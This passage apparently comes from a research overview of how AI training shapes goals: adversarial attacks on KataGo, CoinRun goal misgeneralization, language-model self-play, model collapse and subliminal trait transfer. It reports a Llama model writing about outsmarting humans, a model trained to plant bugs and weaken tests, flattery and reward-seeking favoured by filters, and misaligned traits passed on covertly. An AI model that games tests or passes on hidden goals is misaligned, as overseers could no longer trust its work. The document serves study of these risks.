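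A fairer test changes which actions are available within the game. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary took away actions from self-play agents, mostly in small versions of poker. Removing the most important actions hurt performance far more than removing actions at random, and the agents did not recover with further training. This shows that their skill was brittle, but they could still have been trying to win with the actions they had left.

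AlphaZero's designers also built part of its goal by hand, because they wrote the search to prefer moves with higher estimated results. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns in much the same way, provides better evidence of what training alone can produce. Without search, its network plays about as well as a top-100 European player, although its training targets came from search.

### How superhuman Go programs lose to weak players

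With enough search, KataGo is much stronger than any person. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that beat it in more than 97% of games, using less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker loses even to amateurs. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from records of these games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert could win even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

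KataGo's estimates suggest that it is still trying to win these games. For most of a game it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. KataGo misjudged the position, which is a failure of ability, whereas a program that wasn't trying to win could have estimated correctly that it was losing and carried on anyway.

When KataGo's network played without search, another attacker beat it in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. The attacker then passed too, ending the game while ahead on points. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing until the outcome was settled, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

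The ring trick has been harder to stop. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained KataGo against attackers for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much compute, then won 81% of games against the hardened program at a moderate level of search, again by capturing a ring. A Go program with a different network design had the same weakness. The researchers consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that meets only opponents like itself may seldom explore positions they all misjudge.

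*Impartial Games* (2022) found that AlphaZero-style programs had significant difficulty learning Nim, especially on larger boards. Players in Nim take objects from piles, and the best move depends on a parity calculation. Self-play may therefore fail to teach a program how to win even when the rule for winning is unambiguous.

### CoinRun: running past the reward

In the opposite failure, called goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skill but pursues the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the level. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained the agent for 200 million steps on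 100,000 generated levels, then tested it with the coin in random places.

The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running right and seeking the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

This would not have been clear from the agent's success rate alone, because an agent that runs right collects some coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference could be because the first agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

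To find out what the agent was pursuing, Langosco and colleagues gave some levels an end wall that it could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, which suggests that its goal was to move right rather than to reach the wall. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The critic and the part that chose actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

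They also proposed a formal way to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. It compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. Either the agent is pursuing some reward $R$, or it is a "device" that follows some fixed rule $d$ for reacting to what it observes:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

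Here $\eta$ is the probability of each reward or rule before anyone sees the path. If an agent earns little of the intended reward but $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$, it has a goal other than the intended one. The researchers tried this on artificial paths through a small grid. Paths that headed for the target's old location had a probability above 99.9% of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with about 7% for paths that wandered at random once the starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

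More varied training levels reduce the problem. When just 2% of levels had the coin in a random place, agents went for the coin much more reliably. To see why so few can matter, suppose an agent that only runs right hits a randomly placed coin half the time. It then averages 9.9 points per level, a tenth of a point less than an agent that seeks the coin, so training favors seeking the coin. When the coin is always at the end, both score the same, so longer training gives no reason to switch. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

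Developers can also choose levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score and the score the agent gets. An agent that only runs right has high regret on levels where the coin is elsewhere, so training concentrates on those levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that such methods were more robust than choosing levels at random, though they didn't always find the ideal solution. These methods still need an environment that can produce levels where the two goals conflict.

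The reward alone doesn't determine which substitute goal an agent learns. After training an agent to reach a yellow line, Langosco and colleagues offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. It had generalized by color, while the maze agents that Brown and Young trained relied more on shape. Brown and Young could predict much of their agents' behavior from the order of training tasks, using a simple model of how training attaches value to features. If that holds for larger systems, developers may be able to anticipate some of the unintended variation in goals.

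### From games to language models

These agents show that rewards can train an AI to pursue a goal competently with no human examples to copy. Starting from random weights, reinforcement learning can produce an agent that aims to win at Go, or one that aims to run right, a goal nobody intended. In the second case, the designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, which was getting the coin, so checking results more carefully would not have prevented the mistake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the coin example to illustrate how advanced AI could also learn a wrong goal from a correct reward.

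Language models, however, start reinforcement learning already knowing a lot about goals. The CoinRun agent had to build its goal from whatever features of the screen were easiest to learn. A language model playing the same game would already know what collecting a coin means, and could read an instruction to do it. This knowledge might make the intended goal much easier to learn. It would also let training strengthen other motives that the CoinRun agent couldn't represent, such as pleasing whoever grades the game. Experiments that start from random weights can't measure either effect.

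Human data may matter most when an AI has to deal with people. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and, if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers that seem unfair. Self-play that rewards only money gives an agent no reason to learn this concern for fairness, which is common in human text. Developers who want AI to work well with people therefore have a practical reason to keep human data in training.

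David Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's valuation at $5 billion. If such a system learned without human text, AlphaZero and CoinRun would be a better guide to its goals than they are to the goals of present language models.

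Board games also have a fixed rule about who has won. Checkmate depends only on the position of the pieces, so AlphaZero couldn't earn a win by persuading a referee. Trying to win and trying to earn the reward for winning therefore always led to the same moves. This isn't guaranteed for language models, because their verifiers make mistakes and some models set their own tasks.

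## Language models that set their own training tasks

AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, so each improvement also gave it a stronger opponent to practice against. Language models have no similar source of new tasks. R1-Zero generated its own reasoning, but it needed a collection of questions with known answers. If a model could also write the questions, training could continue beyond the problems people have collected and would rely less on human data.

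### One model in two roles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave both jobs to one model. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input. The Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. As the solver, the model then sees part of this record and has to supply the rest:

- Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
- Given the program and the output, it finds an input that produces that output.
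- Given a description and half of a set of inputs and outputs, it writes a program, which the interpreter tests on the other half.

The interpreter also screens the proposals, accepting a program only if it runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output when run twice. The researchers supplied one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say the model could have started without it.

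The solver's reward is based on whether its answer is correct. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, $\bar r$, over several attempts at the task:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is called a learnability reward. If the solver succeeds twice in eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.75. One success would earn it 0.875, but very hard tasks are a gamble, because the solver may fail every time. If the solver's true chance of success is $q$, the proposer's average reward over eight attempts is

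$$(1-q)-(1-q)^8$$

The proposer's average reward peaks at 0.65, when the solver's success rate $q$ is about 26%. A task that the solver gets right 1% of the time earns only 0.07 on average. As the solver improves, familiar tasks earn the proposer less, so training favors harder ones.

Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, scored 48.6. Larger models gained more. Training the proposer contributed little. Training both the proposer and the solver raised a general Qwen model's score from 39.8 to 46.8, while training only the solver raised it to 45.4. The untrained proposer could already produce reasonable programming exercises because of its pretraining.

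Zhao and colleagues also report several cases of troubling reasoning. In one, which they call an "uh-oh moment", a Llama model trained in this way wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Training neither rewarded nor penalized such remarks, because the interpreter graded only the answers. The Llama model's remark resembles science fiction about AI, as does the paperclip goal that Claude Opus 4 stated. To show that self-set tasks caused such remarks, researchers would have to find that the same Llama model makes them less often before this training, or after training on tasks written by people.

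### Other ways to check the answers

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains models without an outside check on their answers. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions, a second copy answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The first copy gets the most reward when half the answers match the label, and it loses reward for repeating itself. The second copy then trains on the questions where between three and seven of its ten answers matched the label.

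A small Qwen model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Models smaller than this one peaked earlier. Huang and colleagues checked the labels against GPT-4o's answers and found that 79% were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. As the questions got harder, the majority answer used as the label was wrong more often. When that happens, the model gets full reward for repeating the common mistake and none for answering correctly.

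Games avoid this problem because their rules determine who wins. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by having them play against themselves in tic-tac-toe, a tiny form of poker and a negotiation game, in all of which one player's gain was the other's loss. A small Qwen model's average on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0 to 44.5, while fine-tuning on 25,000 game records from a larger model raised it only to 39.7. The tests covered subjects such as mathematics and science, so they don't show whether learning to beat an opponent made the model more competitive in other situations.

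The Meta-led project *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* trains a model in two roles on real software. In one role, the model breaks a project's code, then deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. In the other, it sees what changed in the tests and must repair the code until the original tests pass. This training raised a coding model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and by 7.8 points on a harder benchmark. The trained model did better than a version trained on the same projects with bug reports and tests that people had written or selected.

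Because the prompt asks the model to plant and hide bugs, the model can earn full reward by following instructions, as with inoculation prompting. The practice may therefore be less likely to teach sabotage than it seems. The instructions also had a large effect on the tasks. When simply asked for bugs, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Telling it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes produced better results. By contrast, rewarding the bug writer according to how often the solver succeeded made almost no difference.

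### Where the gains stall

The same paper argues that a clever enough proposer would stop teaching the solver anything. If the proposer can write its own tests, it could write one that passes at random 26% of the time and earn the best possible average reward, whatever the solver did. Requiring the test to give the same result every time wouldn't fully fix this, because the test could calculate a number from the text of the solution and pass only if the number is low enough. The proposer could also keep setting long multiplication problems and add digits whenever the solver improved, which would keep the difficulty ideal while the solver learned almost nothing except multiplication.

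Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) saw a similar narrowing in practice in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean. For each theorem the model hadn't yet proved, a second copy of the model, the proposer, wrote an easier, related one, and a third copy, the guide, scored it for relevance and elegance. After 6.3 million attempts, the system had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model proved in four tries at each. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved.

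Without the guide, the proposer came to write long, convoluted theorems. More than 80% of them ended in a chain of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems. Yet removing the guide lowered the projected final success rate only from 67.1% to 65.5%, and the researchers treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. When they also stopped showing the proposer the unsolved theorems, the method did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Those theorems, which came mostly from human mathematics exercises, mattered more than the model's judgments of elegance.

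Other groups report the same narrowing. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) propose a measure of diversity to counter the drift toward artificially complex theorems. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes models that write themselves questions that look varied but exercise the same skills, and that repeat earlier types of question in later rounds.

Better rewards may not be enough to keep such a loop stable. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to predict the output of programs it had written. Its accuracy started at about 14% and reached 67% to 71% with a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. The filter worked even when the model's predictions were rewarded only for agreeing with its other answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they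 tried, and models rewarded for agreement settled on consistent but wrong answers.

When Pu and colleagues then let 20% of the bad programs through the filter, accuracy was still 65%, but when they let 40% through, it was under 1%. If the filter is treated as a verifier, letting 40% of bad programs through gives a $J$ of 0.6, and Rad and colleagues predict from their analysis of a fixed set of tasks that learning should continue at any positive $J$. In a self-play loop, however, bad tasks also change what the proposer writes next. Even with the strict filter, learning stopped after about 440 steps, and in the late stages fewer than 1% of the proposals entered the training pool.

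Some systems have kept improving for as long as their developers ran them. *MM-Zero* (2026) extends the idea to models that handle images, and its scores were still rising after five rounds, far fewer than the roughly 200 that Bailey and colleagues ran. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies self-play to optimization problems and reports better results than most methods trained on expert data. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that a loop plateaus unless each round offers more that the model can learn. They recommend adding outside material and new sources of tasks. In practice, that often means using things people made, such as the software projects and mathematics exercises in the systems above.

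### Rewarding tasks for being new or interesting

An older line of research aimed for endless variety. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while training the walkers to cross them. POET kept courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and favored ones unlike those it already had. A skill learned on one course could help a walker learn to cross another. *Enhanced POET* (2020) compares the aim of endless variety to evolution, which produced both tall trees and giraffes that could eat their leaves.

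Novelty alone is a poor basis for choosing training tasks, because a program can generate any number of obstacle courses that differ only in the spacing of the holes. *OMNI* (2023) argues that nobody has a good formula for what makes a task interesting, so it uses a language model that has learned from human writing what people find interesting. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes each new environment in code, including the reward. A model then compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is new, surprising or worthwhile. The system can invent tasks that no person has listed, but it still selects them by a standard learned from human text.

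### What people still supply

All the systems in the table except POET rely on a model pretrained on human text. The table lists what else shapes the tasks.

| System | Language of the tasks | What checks the result | What makes a task worth using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | The Python interpreter | The solver sometimes fails |
| R-Zero | Mathematics questions in ordinary language | The solver's majority answer | The solver's answers are split |
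| SPIRAL | Three games chosen by researchers | The rules of the games | The opponent is equally strong |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Code from real projects | The projects' own tests | The solver sometimes fails, and the bug fits the prompt |
| Self-Guided Self-Play (Bailey and colleagues) | Lean | The Lean proof checker | It resembles an unsolved theorem and is elegant |
| POET | Obstacle courses | A fixed reward for getting across | It is new and of medium difficulty |
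| OMNI-EPIC | Simulated worlds written in code | Code written by a language model | A language model finds it interesting |

"Zero data" therefore means that people didn't write the individual training tasks. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, describes its method as zero-data but works within a given set of domain configurations.

Some of these human contributions are more vulnerable to change during training than others. Python and Lean reject anything that breaks their rules, so training can't gradually change them, but ordinary language has no such check. The Self-play SWE-RL paper argues that models practicing only with each other would drift toward more efficient private languages, and recommends continued training on current human language.

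The checker is the most important constraint on goals. Bailey and colleagues point out that a fully general proposer would have to write a reward function as well as a problem. OMNI-EPIC already does this, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge along with the challenger and the solver. Tasks could drift in any direction only if a system also chose among its own reward functions by a standard that doesn't come from people. Learnability is one such standard, and a pointless task would score as well on it as a useful one if the agent succeeded at both about equally often.

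So far, though, weakening these constraints has mostly made systems narrower, and they ended up producing convoluted theorems or confidently wrong answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that collapse is the default outcome when either the filter or the link between reward and reality fails. It also describes language models that talked with each other for many turns and drifted toward the same states whatever the topic. A collapsed model is no longer capable, so its behavior does not add to the range of goals that training can produce.

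A system could also lose its good conduct while keeping its abilities. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work in which an isolated society of self-evolving agents gradually lost its safety alignment. Losing restraint could let motives that earlier training had suppressed take over, though this isn't the same as gaining a new goal.

### Do new tasks bring new goals?

Zhao and colleagues say that the learner itself generates all of its tasks and goals. A goal in this sense could be finding an input that makes a program return 1, and the model stops pursuing it when the task ends. On every task, training rewards an answer that the interpreter accepts. New programs give the model more abilities and more situations to practice in, as new positions did for AlphaZero, but they don't change what is rewarded. Similarly, POET's walkers faced increasingly strange obstacle courses but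 were always rewarded for getting across them.

When language models set their own training tasks, developers can deliberately train for a somewhat wider range of goals. Developers who have a working checker no longer need a collection of exercises to go with it, so they can more easily train a model toward whatever the checker scores.

The effect on accidental spread is less direct. Training on varied tasks may favor motives that earn reward on all of them, such as reward-seeking, and self-play can supply many tasks. How much this matters depends on the checker. In Absolute Zero, a model that aims for the correct output and one that aims for whatever the interpreter accepts would almost always give the same answer, so the reward rarely favors one aim over the other.

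R-Zero rewards its solver for matching the majority's answer, even when that answer is wrong. If GPT-4o's answers are taken as correct, a solver that always gave the right answer in the third round would have matched only 63% of the labels, while one that always predicted the majority's answer would have matched all of them. The reward therefore favors agreement over truth, and more strongly as the labels become less accurate. A solver trained this way might only learn the majority's mistakes, or it might come to aim for agreement itself. A tester could distinguish these by giving the solver problems it can solve, telling it that most copies of the model chose a particular wrong answer, and seeing whether it switches to that answer.

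## What happens when models train on model-made data

Self-play is one way to train on synthetic data, meaning data that models produce. Developers also use models to write ordinary training text, including text for pretraining, the stage that ties a model's motives to human writing. A model trained on such text learns about people partly through other models. If each generation learned mainly from the one before, the tie to human writing would depend on how much of the human content survived repeated copying.

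### How variety disappears

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, used the term "model collapse" for the usual result of training each generation of models on the previous generation's output. In early collapse, models lose rare cases, the "tails" of the distribution. In late collapse, their distribution looks little like the original and often has far less variety. The main cause is that each generation learns from a finite sample. Further errors arise when a network can't represent the data exactly or training doesn't find the best weights.

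*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the sampling problem with a die. Ten rolls of a fair die have a 16% chance of including no 2. If that happens and someone weights a new die to match those rolls, the new die will never land on 2, and neither will any later copy. The rarer an outcome is, the more likely a sample is to miss it.

Variety also shrinks among the cases that remain. Suppose each generation draws $n$ numbers from a bell curve, and the next generation fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood. The new variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does, so the variance comes out slightly too low on average:

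$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{t+1}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2_t$$

With 100 numbers per generation, the expected variance falls by 1% each time. After 100 generations it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original. A few runs with unusually high variance raise this average, and the median run keeps only about 13%. Correcting the formula for its bias keeps the average constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in a single run still goes to zero with probability 1.

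They also tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. The fine-tuned model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block of the articles, the next generation trained on those continuations, and so on for nine generations. When later generations trained on no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with differently colored tails.

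The researchers generated the text by searching for likely continuations, which favors common phrasing even before any copying errors. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how fast ordinary sampling would remove rare text. Large samples also slow collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that a bell curve fitted to $n$ samples takes roughly $n$ generations to lose its spread, and that the time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, anything common would last a very long time.

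Shumailov and colleagues showed that if each generation of a model only copies the one before, a set of separate outcomes eventually shrinks to one, and each outcome's chance of surviving equals its original probability. Suppose that 90% of the characters a model simulates are helpful, 9% flatter the user and 1% are hostile. If each generation copied these characters without selection, about 90% of runs would end with only helpful characters and about 1% with only hostile ones. Separate runs could end with different characters, but none would gain a motive that was missing at the start.

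### Keeping the old data

In most of these experiments, each generation's data replaces the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each new batch to everything collected earlier. They analyzed a simple linear model that learns to predict a number from noisy examples. If $C$ is the first model's error, the error after $n$ generations is

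$$E_{\text{replace}} = C\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,C$$

After 100 generations, replacing the data each generation multiplies the original error by 100, while accumulating it multiplies the error by about 1.63. With accumulation, the batch added in generation $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data, so its noise moves the fitted model $1/i$ as far. The error measure squares that distance, so the batch adds $1/i^2$ times the original error, and the total never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ times the original.

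Language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters behaved similarly when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained them on simple children's stories. Their loss rose when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Part of the advantage of accumulating comes from having more data. But when the researchers used an equally large synthetic dataset without the earlier data, models still got worse, though more slowly.

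Accumulation is closer to what developers do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta trained successive Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, presumably with older human text still included. However, rare cases can be lost even when the error stays bounded. In an experiment on face images, models trained on accumulated data still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. The share of original data also keeps falling under accumulation, to a tenth after ten equal batches.

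### How much training text models now write

Developers of strong models rarely release their data, so the best figures come from more open projects. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes about 10 trillion synthetic pretraining tokens. Four of the models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, so models may have written nearly half of it. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that the data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the American company Arcee's largest model, whose full data mix had 20 trillion tokens.

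*It's All Training* (2026) describes small models that developers trained from scratch on synthetic text alone, which other models had generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Almost every sentence the new models learned from was machine-written, though people supplied the source articles.

These models haven't collapsed. The largest K2-Horizon model ranks first or second on most agentic and coding benchmarks in a comparison with four other open models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses also kept falling into 2026, which would be surprising if their training text were deteriorating badly.

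The type of synthetic text matters, though. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When the data budget was large, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds natural web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Rephrased text showed no sign of collapse, but mixtures that included newly written "textbooks" showed patterns that theories of collapse predict. The model supplies most of the content of a generated textbook, but only rewords a person's content when it rephrases a page. Most of the synthetic data made for Arcee, about 6.5 trillion tokens, was rephrased web text, which is the safer kind.

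Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of training on model-made text, and their best mixtures had about 30% rephrased text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) finds that the best share of synthetic text rose from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 25% for one with 6 billion. Both results give developers a practical reason to keep human text in their training data for now.

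### What a filter adds

Most developers who train on a model's outputs keep only those that pass a test or that people prefer. This filtering pushes the distribution of outputs in the same direction every round, whereas training on unfiltered outputs makes it drift at random.

Suppose a model gives three kinds of advice: plain, overconfident and flattering. A filter keeps 50% of the plain answers, 60% of the overconfident ones and 75% of the flattering ones. The next model learns to reproduce the mix of answers that passed.

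| Rounds of filtering | Plain | Overconfident | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 65.1% | 27.9% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.3% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 30.2% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 5.4% | 94.2% |

Overconfident advice becomes more common at first because it beats plain advice, but it then loses to flattery. A developer who stopped after five rounds could easily misjudge where the process was heading.

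*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the general case. A person or program repeatedly picks one output from a group, favoring those with a higher reward $r$, and the next model trains only on the picks. With very large groups, each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor proportional to $e^r$. After $t$ rounds, the resulting model matches the optimal RLHF solution with a penalty of $\beta = 1/t$. Going from ten rounds to twenty is therefore equivalent to halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05, which can make a one-in-a-million behavior nearly universal if the model produces it often enough for it to appear in the groups.

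The process ends with the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce, in their original proportions relative to one another. Selection can therefore make a rare motive dominant, but it can't introduce a new one except through the side effects of training on shared weights.

Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated the effect with an image generator trained on ten classes of pictures. They kept 2,500 of every 50,000 generated images, favoring those that a classifier rated as likely to be airplanes, and within ten rounds the generator made almost only airplanes. They then favored images that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class. The mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. In the same way, a filter for good code could favor a motive that the developers never thought about.

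People sometimes filter model-made data without intending to. The image service Midjourney shows users four pictures and lets them enlarge a favorite, and a public dataset collects the favorites. A company that trains on that dataset optimizes its model for the tastes of Midjourney's users.

Keeping some original data in training weakens this pull. In the advice example, if half of each round's training data comes from the original distribution, flattery settles at about 8% instead of approaching 100%. Ferbach and colleagues found that mixing in real images kept their ten classes roughly balanced while the average reward still rose. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator when someone deliberately corrupted the selection.

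Selection can also prevent collapse, as it did in the self-play loops that filtered out broken programs. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a network to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra. It was right about 20% of the time. A new network trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse, despite having 50 times as much data. Training only on answers close to the truth nearly doubled the accuracy. For 60% of the problems, the original network's 50 leading candidates included a right answer, but its ranking often failed to put that answer first, so the filter added information that the ranking lacked.

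A more capable model isn't always a better filter. Feng and colleagues found that Llama 3 wrote better news summaries than Llama 2, but using it to choose among Llama 2's summaries worked only about as well as choosing at random, and less well than letting Llama 2 choose.

### Traits hidden in number lists

Model-made data can pass on traits that filters don't detect. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that seems unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. In one version of their basic experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on what remained. The student was a copy of the same starting model without the instruction, and after the fine-tuning it named owls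 as its favorite animal more often. They reported similar transfer through computer code and written reasoning, and for misaligned behavior as well as favorite animals.

A shared starting point helps because the same change in weights can affect both numbers and animals. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometric explanation. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights and $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$ the teacher's, where $\Delta$ has length 1. If training on the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights by $\delta$, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

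$$\|\delta\|^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta^{\top}\Delta$$

If $\delta$ points even partly in the teacher's direction, a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher in general, including in its preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions, imitating any of the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights at least partly toward the teacher. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because the same change could have a different effect in its network.

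Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the main result but found large differences between models and traits. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, a Qwen model chose him as its favorite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% after training on ordinary model-made numbers. For some animals the effect was reversed, and the model Ministral showed almost no effect. When the teacher preferred pandas, a simple classifier could barely distinguish its number lists from ordinary ones, which suggests that such data would be hard to screen.

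Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. The effect disappeared in their tests when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of answers when the prompt contained the same introductory text as in training, but in 13% without that text, close to the 9% measured before training.

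The claim about LoRA now looks too strong, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in a small model after training all its weights. They also found some transfer between models that didn't share a starting point, though usually much less. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student, and the typical increase when it did.

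| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Developers often meet the conditions for strong transfer because they collect outputs from one training run and use them to train another copy of the same base model, as DeepSeek did for R1. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. A few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the effect. K2-Horizon's smallest model went through a stage of on-policy distillation with several teachers.

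A preference for owls is very different from a goal, and these tests mostly measure what a model says it likes. If goals can be passed on in the same way, a goal that arises by accident in one training run could carry over to the next. For example, a reward-seeking model could write correct math solutions that pass every check, and a student trained on them might become reward-seeking too. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering data for its meaning may not be enough to control which traits a student inherits. This would widen the range of goals that training produces by accident, because the student's developers could get a motive that appears in neither their data nor their reward. It would add little to the range that developers can produce deliberately, since anyone who can give the teacher a trait can usually give it to the student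 directly.

### Does losing the tails loosen the anchor?

Training on model-made data should first narrow the range of characters a base model can produce. Rare characters disappear before common ones, so Armstrong's saints and serial killers would disappear before ordinary people. With fewer unusual characters in the base model, later rewards would have fewer unusual motives to select. Developers who wanted a missing character back would have to add text about it to the training data, and Tice and colleagues' experiment suggests that a small amount could be enough.

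A loss that favors the typical can still do harm. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that collapse may come earlier and be more severe for less common languages and marginalized communities, because the data covers them thinly. A model could become more human-like on average while representing fewer of the people whose values it should take into account.

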